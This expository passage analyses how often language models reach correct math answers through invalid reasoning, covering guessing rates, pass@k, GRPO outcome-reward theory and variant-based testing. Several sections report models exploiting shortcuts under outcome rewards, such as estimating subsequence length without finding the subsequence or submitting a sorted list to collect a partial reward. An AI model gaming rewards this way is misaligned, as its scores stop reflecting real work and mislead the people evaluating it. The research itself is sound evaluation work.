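The IMO problems have the lowest β, meaning invalid solutions reached the correct answer less often there than elsewhere, but they also have the highest false positive rate, because none of the solutions were valid and so every correct answer was a false positive. There were only 13 correct answers, so the true share with sound reasoning could still be as high as about 20%. The OpenMathReasoning problems have the highest β but the lowest false positive rate, because the models reasoned soundly on more than half of them. The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning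 solutions that were flawed, but in the detailed results 57.7% is the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning.

A β of 0.67 means that about two-thirds of invalid solutions still ended in the correct answer. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a correct answer raised the chance that the solution was valid from 40% to 50%. A wrong answer was far more informative, because none of the solutions with wrong answers was valid.

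Blind guessing can't explain a β this high on problems with many possible answers. The models must often have had a good way to find the answer but couldn't or didn't prove it. In their full dataset, which also includes proof problems, Guo and colleagues classed 34.1% of the flawed solutions as guesses, such as spotting a pattern and not proving it. They classed 59.8% as logical fallacies, a broad category for faulty reasoning that didn't fit their narrower types. A solution with a sound plan and one bad inference counts as invalid, just as a guess does, but it is much more likely to reach the correct answer.

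### Step errors by difficulty, and inequalities

In ProcessBench, a set of solutions published by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, solutions with correct final answers contained errors more often on harder problems. Human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one, in solutions written by open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. The share of correct-answer solutions with an error was 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

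These are false positive rates, and converting them to β requires the models' accuracy. That accuracy can't be calculated from the sample, because Zheng's team chose equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect answers. If a model answered 30% of the Omni-MATH problems correctly and 51.8% of those answers were false positives, β would be 0.18. At 60% accuracy, it would be 0.44.

Inequality problems have produced some of the largest gaps between scores for answers alone and scores that also require valid steps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng and colleagues tested models on problems that ask for either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. Automated judges checked the answer and the steps. Even top models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, passed all the checks on fewer than 10% of problems, and requiring valid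 steps lowered scores by as much as 65.5 points. β can't be smaller than this gap, so it was at least 0.655 for the model with that drop.

A classic example shows why the best constant is so much easier to find than to justify. Suppose the task is to find the largest C such that

x/(y + z) + y/(z + x) + z/(x + y) ≥ C

for all positive x, y and z. Setting all three equal gives 3/2, which is the correct answer, but this only shows that C can't be larger than 3/2. A proof must also show that the sum is never smaller than 3/2. One way is to write a, b and c for the three denominators and add 3 to the sum, which turns it into (a + b + c)(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)/2. The product of the two brackets is always at least 9, so the original sum is at least 9/2 − 3, or 3/2. A solver can get the answer from the first step alone.

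### Results for models from 2026

The 2025 rates are too low for the best later models. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked models for rigorous solutions to 382 competition problems with final answers, most of them from contests that require proofs. A solution passed if its answer was correct and every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI documented in July 2026, passed on 93.4% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 86.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 72.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%.

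The paper doesn't report final-answer accuracy separately, but a model's pass rate sets an upper limit on its false positive rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 6.6% of the problems, so even if all its final answers were correct, only 6.6% of them would be false positives. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This limit is not useful for a weak model like Qwen3-8B, which passed only 8.1% of the problems and so could have a false positive rate as high as 91.9%.

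The grader was another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which solved only 41.1% of the problems itself. Its verdicts matched a stronger check on 93.5% of 200 solutions, so grading errors are about as common as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Sol's ceiling could therefore be several points too low or too high, but it is still far below the 50% that Guo and colleagues measured. These results also don't constrain β, which could have any value from 0 to 1 whatever the pass rate.

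Research problems remain harder. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of problems that has been updated since, had mathematicians grade solutions to problems they had written themselves. GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the problems. On the 45 that had both graded proofs and follow-up questions with final answers, it scored 75% on the follow-ups. The gap between these scores does not measure how often correct answers came with invalid proofs, because the follow-ups were separate tasks and often asked for less than the main problem did. Across models, scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.51, so the follow-ups were a useful but quite loose guide to the proofs.

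One of these problems is to find a formula for the number N of certain graphs in terms of a whole number g, with follow-up questions about g = 3, 8 and 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly computed N for g = 2, 3 and 4, then claimed without justification that the formula was quadratic. It still got credit for N = 9 at g = 3. The quadratic that fits these three values gives 119 at g = 8, where the true value is 114, and about 250 million at g = 10,000, where the true value is about 111 billion. Of the three follow-up questions, a correct answer to the one about g = 10,000 would be by far the best evidence that the solver had found the formula.

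### Why the rates differ

The next table sets the main measurements side by side. The percentages for the Open Proof Corpus are the estimates above.

| Solver and problems | Graders | Standard | Valid solutions among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Open Proof Corpus | Contest-trained judges | At least 5 of 7 points | About 91% |
| o3, Open Proof Corpus | Contest-trained judges | At least 5 of 7 points | About 67% |
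| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Guo and colleagues | Graduate students | Every step follows | 50% |
| Open-weight models, ProcessBench, GSM8K | Human experts | No wrong step | 96.5% |
| Open-weight models, ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | Human experts | No wrong step | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Petrov and colleagues | Language model | Every step justified | At least about 93% |

Difficulty has a large effect, partly because harder problems have a lower share of valid solutions, p, which raises the false positive rate even if β stays the same. Comparing the IMO and OpenMathReasoning problems shows that this effect can outweigh a large difference in β in the opposite direction.

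The type of problem affects β itself. In a routine calculation, the lines that produce the answer also justify it, so a solver who makes a mistake usually gets the wrong number. This is probably one reason ProcessBench has so few false positives on GSM8K. But when a problem asks for a maximum or for all solutions, a solver can find the answer through an example or a search without proving it. Many IMO problems with final answers are of these two types, and the proof takes most of the work. Contests such as AIME are marked by answer, so problem writers have more reason to make the answer hard to reach.

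The prompt affects what solvers write. Dekoninck's team asked for a proof and warned that judges would penalize any skipped step. Guo and colleagues asked for a final answer and a detailed solution path on problems with a final answer, and requested formal proofs only on proof problems. A model asked for a solution path may leave out an argument that it would have included in a proof. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts became less common when the prompt demanded a proof that no other answer was possible.

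The share of correct answers with valid solutions also depends on how strict the graders are. Guo's graders were stricter than the Open Proof Corpus judges, who could forgive small faults. If a more lenient grader had passed 40 of their 59 false positives, that share would have risen from 50% to 84%, and β would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.40. Nobody has regraded those solutions, so 40 is only an illustration, but it shows that the difference in strictness alone could account for much of the gap between the two studies.

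The standard can't explain the difference between o3 and Gemini in the Open Proof Corpus, because both models received the same problems and prompt, and the same judges graded their solutions. Their final-answer accuracy was similar, so grading only the final answers would have ranked them about equal.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between correct answers and valid reasoning is smaller in larger models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap was about 16 points and grew with model size, possibly because larger models knew more answers without needing to reason. The paper itself found that the gap shrank for the best and largest models, and attributes this to more honest reasoning and less reliance on superficial patterns.

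Both findings can be right. The gap between the share of correct answers and the share of valid solutions is (1 − p)β. A small model with p = 0.2 and β = 0.2 has a gap of 16 points. Suppose a larger model has p = 0.4 but also gives correct answers more often when its solution is invalid, so that its β is 0.5. Its gap is 30 points. A better model with the same β and p = 0.9 has a gap of only 5 points. The gap can therefore grow and then shrink as models improve, and a small gap doesn't show that a model has stopped reaching correct answers through invalid solutions.

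### Unwritten and missing justifications

A low share of valid solutions may reflect unwritten justifications rather than lucky answers. Suppose a solver writes that 7¹⁰⁰ ends in 1 because 100 is a multiple of 4. The missing reason is that 7⁴ = 2,401 ends in 1, so multiplying by 7⁴ never changes the last digit. A solver who knew this but left it out could write the same sentence as one who had no justification and had only noticed that 7⁴ and 7⁸ both end in 1.

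Petrov and colleagues tested how much unwritten justification can matter by asking models for shorter solutions to the same problems. A mild request for brevity lowered the pass rate by a median of 5.5 points across 11 models, and a strong one by 10.9 points. The worst-affected model lost 31.7 points. The team attributes the losses to models skipping important steps or asserting them without proof. The models could presumably have supplied many of the missing arguments, since they had justified more of their solutions under the ordinary prompt.

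Suppose that a model has the correct answer on 90% of problems and that shorter writing doesn't change its answers. With a pass rate of 86.3%, its false positive rate is 4% and its β is 0.27. If a request for brevity lowers the pass rate by 10.9 points, the false positive rate rises to 16% and β to 0.59. The model is still just as able to find answers, but a reader of these figures might think that it had started guessing.

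Some of the gap in *Right Is Not Enough* may have the same cause. The graded solutions averaged only about five steps, with a maximum of 13, which leaves little room for a full argument on an olympiad problem. An error category such as "logical fallacies" doesn't show how often the model could have completed the steps it wrote. There may be another explanation for o3. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found 114 in which the model openly said it couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of these were o3's. Some of o3's correct answers without valid proofs may also have come with an admission that a step was missing.

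A solution may lack a step because the solver didn't write it down or because the solver never had an argument for it. A reader who needs a complete proof can reject the solution in either case. A reader who wants to know whether the solver was lucky should ask for the missing step. If the solver supplies it, they probably had the argument all along and didn't write it down, although they may have worked it out only after being asked.

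It also helps to check whether the skipped claim is true, since more explanation can't justify a false one. Automated graders can miss this. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a grader that often treated a false general claim as merely unjustified and gave partial credit, even though the whole method depended on the claim. Confident wording can also mislead people. On the research problems Schmitt and colleagues collected, models often made a single unjustified simplification and attributed it to a "well-known result".

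## Answers picked from many attempts or rewarded in training

A solver who may try a problem many times, and needs only one correct answer, can get a long way by guessing. Suppose that the attempts are independent and that none of them contains a valid solution. Each attempt misses the correct answer with probability 1 − β, so all k of them miss it with probability (1 − β)ᵏ. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

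1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

For example, 1,024 uniform random guesses among the integers from 0 to 999 include the correct answer 64% of the time. A guesser who never repeated a number would always find it within 1,000 tries.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts has a correct final answer. Some researchers treat its value at large k as a measure of what a model can solve. The table gives pass@k for a solver that never finds a valid solution.

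| β | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

FrontierMath sets a 1% limit on the chance of guessing a problem's answer, but even at that rate, 100 independent guesses have a 63% chance of including the correct answer. Models tend to repeat their answers, so their chance would usually be lower.

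### One problem and many problems

On a single problem with fixed p and β, the chance that an attempt with a correct answer is valid doesn't depend on how many failures came before it. With the earlier values of 0.02 for p and 0.05 for β, that chance is 29% whether it is the first attempt or the thousandth.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a solver can solve the problem if the solver had many attempts. Compare a solver that validly solves a problem half the time with one that never does, and let β, the chance that an attempt without a valid solution still gives the correct answer, be 0.05 for both. On one attempt, the first solver is correct 52.5% of the time and the second 5%, so a correct answer is 10.5 times as likely from the first. Over ten attempts, their chances of at least one correct answer are 99.9% and 40%, so learning only that a solver succeeded at least once favors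 the first by a ratio of 2.5. After 100 attempts, both have almost certainly succeeded at least once, so learning this barely helps tell them apart.

Across a whole set of problems, however, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid solution as k grows, because the problems that a solver first gets right at large k are mostly those where its p is small. For example, if p is 0.5 for half the problems on a test and 0.01 for the rest, and β is 0.05 throughout, then 87% of the problems that the solver gets right on the first attempt have valid solutions. Of those it first gets right on the tenth attempt, only 18% do, because by then it has already answered nearly all the easy problems.

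Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs written by models. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and accepted the first program that passed a short list of tests. They then used a longer list of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, and they give the same explanation, that the tasks still unsolved after a few tries are harder. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

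The number of attempts worth making therefore depends on how harmful it is to accept an invalid solution. If a valid solution gains 1 point and an invalid one loses c points, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being valid is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. On the imaginary test, that chance is 81% when the first correct answer comes on the second attempt and 71% when it comes on the third, so the solver should stop after two. Stroebl and colleagues found that when c was 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, even if the attempts were free.

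### Pass@k in practice

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a perfect score means very little. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@k of 1 on a set of probability problems when k was 8,192. The correct answers took only 30 different values. Guessing uniformly among them would give an even chance of success within 21 attempts and a 99% chance within 136.

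One proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts are correct. Suppose model A is right half the time on every problem, while model B is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is still 50%, so A looks far better. But at τ = 0.8, Cover@τ is 0% for A and 50% for B.

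The two measures are closely related. If a model is right with probability a on one problem, then

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵃ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ,

and averaging over problems makes pass@k a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. When k is 1, every threshold counts equally. When k is 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.0045, so pass@1,024 mostly counts the problems that a model gets right more than about once in several hundred tries. On a harder version of the probability problems, the untrained model beat the trained ones at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply at a threshold of only 0.025. Cover@τ says nothing about validity, however. A coin-tosser passes a threshold of 0.2 on every yes-or-no question, and a shortcut that always works passes any threshold.

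Someone has to read the solutions to find out how many of the extra correct answers are valid. Wang and colleagues had annotators do this for several ways of using more attempts, including best-of-N, in which a second model scores N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Accuracy generally rose with N whether they counted all correct answers or only valid solutions, but the gap between the two counts persisted. On 90 AIME problems, pass@N (the same measure as pass@k) had a much higher false positive rate than best-of-N. Much of its large lead in correct answers disappeared once the annotators removed the false positives, so even a perfect method of choosing among the attempts would gain less than pass@N suggests. The team didn't test models that write long reasoning before they answer, which have since become standard.

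Mang and colleagues report verified pass@N, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of N attempts has both a correct answer and a valid solution, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For their 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, ordinary pass@N kept rising with N, while verified pass@N seemed to level off at around 64 attempts and was 26.7% after 1,024. The reported gap between the two measures is 31.2 points. If that figure is also for 1,024 attempts, ordinary pass@1,024 was about 58%, which is lower than the 64% expected from uniform guessing. The model did solve some problems and wasn't guessing uniformly, but a reader couldn't tell either from the 58% alone.

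The verified figure is more informative because if p had been as high as 0.01 on a problem, 1,024 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a valid solution. So p was probably around 0.001 or less on most of the problems the model never validly solved.

### The theorem of Wen and colleagues

Training can select for correct answers too. Developers have a model write several responses to each problem, then adjust the model so that responses with correct answers become more likely and the others less likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

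Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that under certain assumptions, rewarding correct final answers favors valid reasoning over guessing. Their theorem is about GRPO, a common training method. GRPO takes each response's reward (1 or 0), subtracts the average reward of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

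Let α be the probability that a valid solution ends in the correct answer, which is 1 − s in terms of the slip rate. The average reward in a large group is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

Valid solutions earn α on average, and invalid ones earn β. Subtracting μ gives

- α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β) for valid solutions
- β − μ = −p(α − β) for invalid solutions.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes valid solutions more likely. The proof also assumes that the group is large enough for the average and spread of its rewards to be stable, and that those rewards aren't all the same. It applies to the training problems and doesn't guarantee improvement on new ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β when a model has a bias that happens to produce correct answers.

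The assumption that α exceeds β is usually easy to meet, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that of 100 responses, 10 are valid, 45 are false positives and 45 have wrong answers. The average reward is 0.55, and valid solutions and false positives each score 0.45 above it. Invalid solutions as a group score below the average only because half of them have wrong answers.

Suppose training made all the correct responses more common by the same factor until the wrong ones disappeared. Accuracy would rise to 100%. The share of valid solutions would rise from 10% to 18%, as the theorem predicts, but 45 out of every 55 correct answers would still be false positives. β would rise from 0.5 to 1, so α would no longer exceed it and training would no longer favor valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

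By a similar calculation, a particular shortcut that reaches the correct answer in a fraction b of its uses has a positive average advantage whenever b is greater than μ, the model's current accuracy. A shortcut that works 20% of the time becomes more common while the model is right 5% of the time, and less common once the model is right 60% of the time. One that works 95% of the time becomes more common for almost the whole of training. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it averages over all invalid solutions.

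*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training can succeed even if the checker makes random errors, as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. The paper itself studies systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

### CoT-Pass@K and its judge

Wen and colleagues also wanted to explain a puzzling result. Training on outcome rewards raises pass@1, but at large K the original model often catches up with the trained one or overtakes it. A popular explanation was that training only makes a model find more quickly what it could already find. They suspected that many of the original model's late successes were false positives, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and valid reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes.)

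They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the original model's training data ended. The improvement was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

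An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. At large K, a judge's mistakes accumulate just as lucky guesses do. For example, a solver might never produce a valid solution but still reach the correct answer in 5% of attempts (β = 0.05). If the judge wrongly accepts the reasoning in 2% of those cases, each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting as a valid success. After 1,024 attempts, the solver's measured CoT-Pass@K is 64%, although the true value is zero.

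To guard against the judge's mistakes, the team ran it several times on each solution and reported results under three rules, requiring one, most or all verdicts to be favorable. They also checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. Requiring every verdict to be favorable helps if the judge's mistakes vary from run to run, but not if it misses the same error every time. Leniency alone probably wouldn't create the trained model's lead, since it would mostly benefit the model with more false positives, which the team believes was the original. But a judge that rejected valid but untidy solutions could exaggerate the lead if the original model wrote more of them.

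They also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, when the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning.

Other work supports part of their case. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that training a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards generally reduced its errors in derivation, copying and arithmetic more than training it on worked reasoning did. This study also used another model as the judge. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that the steps of grade-school solutions became more coherent after training, but warns that this doesn't guarantee that a whole solution is valid.

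*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on outcome rewards, its accuracy improved steadily, but false positives stayed at around 30% of its correct answers, as judged by the larger Qwen3-32B. This is close to the imaginary case in which all correct responses grow in proportion. It also implies that β rose. For example, if accuracy went from 20% to 60% while false positives stayed at 30% of correct answers, β would have gone from 0.07 to 0.31.

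### Extra weight for rare successes

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the chance of a correct answer into the chance of reaching it by reasoning and the chance of reaching it any other way. This is p + (1 − p)β in different symbols. They criticize how GRPO weights the two parts.

When rewards take only two values, the advantage of a correct response is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct responses in its group. In a group of 16 with eight correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. The larger advantage makes sense if that response used good reasoning that the model rarely produces. But on a four-option question, 16 random guesses would produce four correct answers on average, so a model with only one has done worse than chance, and training still gives that response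 nearly four times the weight it would have in a group with eight correct.

Whether the extra weight does harm depends on β, which is high when answers are easy to guess. Developers can filter out guessable questions, but by the paper's count, 56% of the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH have answers from a small set, mostly integers between −100 and 100. The share is 69% at the easiest level, where a weak model is most likely to have its first successes.

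The paper's claim that sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers would score 20.6% is incorrect. The most common answer, 2, is correct for only 2.69% of the problems, and choosing randomly among the ten can't score higher on average than always answering 2. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among those ten.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same weight. It raised a half-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight tests from 34.2% to 36.6%, and most of the larger gains came on questions with few possible answers. The SAT mathematics score rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. Every SAT score in the paper fits a test of 64 questions, so this gain amounts to four questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by three points. All of these scores count final answers, and the paper says it hasn't measured any growth in reasoning ability. In some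 of its examples, the model trained with ordinary GRPO derived the right result and then chose the wrong letter, so part of the gain may come from fewer such slips.

### When the written reasoning stops mattering

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and calculations, and measured two properties of its reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they gave the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini with the answer removed, and checked whether it reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

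Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. The team then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked better than training with reasoning, by about 5 points on average. The model had apparently learned to do these tasks without using its written reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning worked better by 18 points.

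Neither measure tests whether a solution is valid. A flawless solution scores low on causal importance if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the solution, and reasoning with missing or faulty steps can still lead GPT-4o-mini to the same answer twice. These results are therefore mainly about whether the written steps produced the answer. They don't refute the theorem, but they show that accuracy can rise without the answers coming from the written steps.

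Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two tasks whose full solutions a program can check, so they didn't need a judge. One is to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The other is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For example, in 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606. Each problem had exactly one best solution, but training rewarded the model only for giving the correct size, which is 3 in this example.

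On the scheduling task, the solutions improved along with the answers. Across 256 attempts per problem, the model's most frequent selection of activities was correct on 0.4% of problems before training and about 34% after. On the subsequence task, the reported lengths became more accurate, but the subsequences remained poor. The model soon stopped writing any reasoning. Its answers also became fairly predictable from simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise. These features explained none of the variation in the answers before training and 74% after. The model had apparently learned to estimate the subsequence's length without finding the subsequence.

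### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A model can write valid solutions more often while relying on them less to reach its answers, so Wen's results and Yu's can both be right.

The rest may depend on whether a model has a shortcut that succeeds more often than its current reasoning. This would explain the contrast between Alam and Rastogi's two tasks, if the size of a schedule is harder to estimate than the length of a subsequence. It would also explain why small answer spaces cause problems, and why Wen and colleagues saw clear gains on AIME, where blind guesses almost never earn a reward. It doesn't explain why the false positive rate stayed flat in Ding's study but fell in Wen's, since both teams trained on much the same problems. The teams used different models and judges, and either difference could be responsible.

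The effect of outcome rewards also depends on how the model reasons before training. In Yu's experiments, tasks where the reasoning was sufficient before training tended to have sufficient reasoning afterward, with a correlation of 0.62. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the team first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. Outcome rewards then raised both measures instead of lowering them. This suggests that outcome rewards mostly strengthen whichever successful habits a model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

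A direct test would be to have people grade samples of responses from several stages of training, then calculate p and β for each stage. If β falls, training is reducing the use of shortcuts, as Wen and colleagues expect. If β rises along with accuracy, some of the improvement is coming from shortcuts.

### Rewarding the solution as well as the answer

Outcome rewards score a false positive as highly as a valid solution, so a reward that distinguishes them should do better. Mang and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems. One copy earned rewards for correct answers. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each problem, and a small model scored each response against the list from 0 to 10.

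Verified pass@1,024 on AIME 2024 was 26.7% for the first copy and 62.6% for the second. Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 for the first copy to 50 for the second, and solutions that neglected a precondition fell from 232 to 113. The second copy wrote longer solutions, but length itself didn't help, since longer responses were somewhat less likely to pass as valid.

The paper acknowledges that the second copy may have benefited from Gemini's knowledge of the problems as well as from the attention to reasoning, because Gemini, a much stronger model, wrote the criteria. Gemini also judged the results, although a comparison with human graders found no bias toward the second copy. Among correct answers, 17.6% of those with a full reward score of 10 were still false positives, compared with 98.2% of those with a score of 0. The reward was imperfect, but it separated good solutions from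 bad ones far better than the final answer could.

Ding and colleagues used a simpler reward of 1 for a valid solution, 0 for a false positive and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, most answers are wrong, so the average reward is negative and a false positive still scores above it. Once valid solutions outnumber wrong answers, the average is positive and training starts to discourage false positives. The team wanted this delay because, in an earlier trial, penalizing false positives as heavily as wrong answers had improved final accuracy but slowed early gains. The new reward lowered the false positive rate and raised accuracy on AIME.

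A reward for the wrong part of a solution can be worse than none. Alam and Rastogi got much better subsequences when they rewarded the exact subsequence instead of its length. But when they rewarded only the first step of the standard method for the scheduling task, sorting the activities by finishing time, accuracy fell to almost zero because the model learned to submit the sorted list as its answer.

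## Several correct answers from the same solver

A guesser with a one-in-ten chance on each question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting three in a row if the guesses are independent. In general, m guesses that each have probability g of being correct are all correct with probability gᵐ, so each further correct answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/g. An examiner can therefore make up for a small answer space by asking more questions. Ten true-or-false questions are as hard to guess as one question with 1,024 equally likely answers.

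Shortcuts don't behave like this, because one that works once will often work again, as in the repeated attempts at the snail problem.

### The floor set by a shared shortcut

Suppose that an examiner sets m versions of a problem, and compare a solver that validly solves them all with one that validly solves none. The second solver has, with probability h, a shortcut that works on every version. Otherwise it guesses each answer separately. It gets all m right with probability

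βₘ = h + (1 − h)gᵐ.

The table uses h = 0.02 and g = 0.1. In the last column, p is the probability, before the test, that the solver can validly solve this kind of problem.

| Correct answers, m | Guessing alone, gᵐ | With the shortcut, βₘ | Likelihood ratio, 1/βₘ | P(valid given all correct), p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 8.5 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 34 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 48 | 0.84 |
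| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.020 | 50 | 0.85 |

The second and third correct answers add substantial evidence, but the next seven add almost none, because the first three practically rule out guessing and leave only the shortcut. An examiner who treated the answers as independent would cube 0.118 and get a likelihood ratio of about 609 for three correct answers, but the true ratio is 48.

Requiring more correct answers can weaken the evidence if valid solvers sometimes slip. A valid solver who slips on 10% of versions gets three right 73% of the time and ten right 35% of the time. If a solver using the shortcut never slips, the likelihood ratio is 35 for three correct answers and 17 for ten.

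Adding a version on which the shortcut fails is much better than adding another ordinary one. If the solver has to guess on that version, it and three ordinary versions give a β of 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or 0.0021, and a ratio of about 480. A fourth ordinary version would have left the ratio at 50. To write the new version, the examiner has to suspect a particular shortcut, and a valid solver must still be able to solve it.

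### Changing the numbers

The easiest way to make new versions is to change the numbers. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) did this with contest problems and gave models up to five versions of each. Its strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 93.4% on the original problems, 87.0% on average across the versions, and 76.7% on the strict score. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 81.5%, 75.2% and 61.3%.

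Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score and attribute the drops to contaminated training data and inconsistent reasoning. But ordinary slips also lower a strict score. A solver with a valid method who slips 5% of the time would pass all five versions of a problem only 77% of the time. The smaller drop, from the originals to the average version, is better evidence that a model remembered some answers, although it comes from only 30 contest problems.

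Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a solver who remembered the answer, but it often fails to expose other shortcuts. One of the problems asks for x + y, where x and y are positive, y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². Four variants replace the 4 with 9, 16, 25 or 36. Taking square roots in the original gives two cases, x − y = 2y and y − x = 2y. The first leads to the correct answer, 36, and the second is impossible because it makes x negative. A solver who never considers the second case will still get the original and all four variants right, because that case makes x negative in every one.

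If the number were 1/4 instead, the second case would give a real solution, x = 1/8 and y = 1/4. An examiner could then ask for the sum of all possible values of x + y, which is 6. A solver who missed the second case would answer 45/8. This version would be a better test for the missing step than any number of versions with larger squares.

### Altering the answer choices

An examiner can change the options in a multiple-choice question without changing the question itself. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) used 26 versions of each five-option question in MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. They shuffled the options, replaced wrong ones with "none of the above", or cut the list down to the correct option and one wrong one.

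GPT-4o answered 85% of the original questions correctly and got all 26 versions right for 73% of the questions. Two small medical models, MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3, had scores close to each other on the original questions (74% and 73%) but differed widely in how consistently they chose the correct option. MedLlama3 got every version right for 18% of the questions, and BioMedical Llama3 did so for 31%.

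A model that guesses blindly or favors a certain position in the list has practically no chance of passing all 26 versions. GPT-4o's smaller loss could be mostly due to slips, since a 1% slip rate on each version is enough to spoil 23% of the questions. A full set of correct answers, which Cavalin and colleagues treat as a sign of real knowledge, is good evidence that the model can identify the correct option. But that option appears in every version, so a model that has memorized its wording can pick it out each time. To detect this, an examiner would have to change the patient's details so that a different option became correct.

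The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and all its models except GPT-4o are small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Problems where the old method stops working

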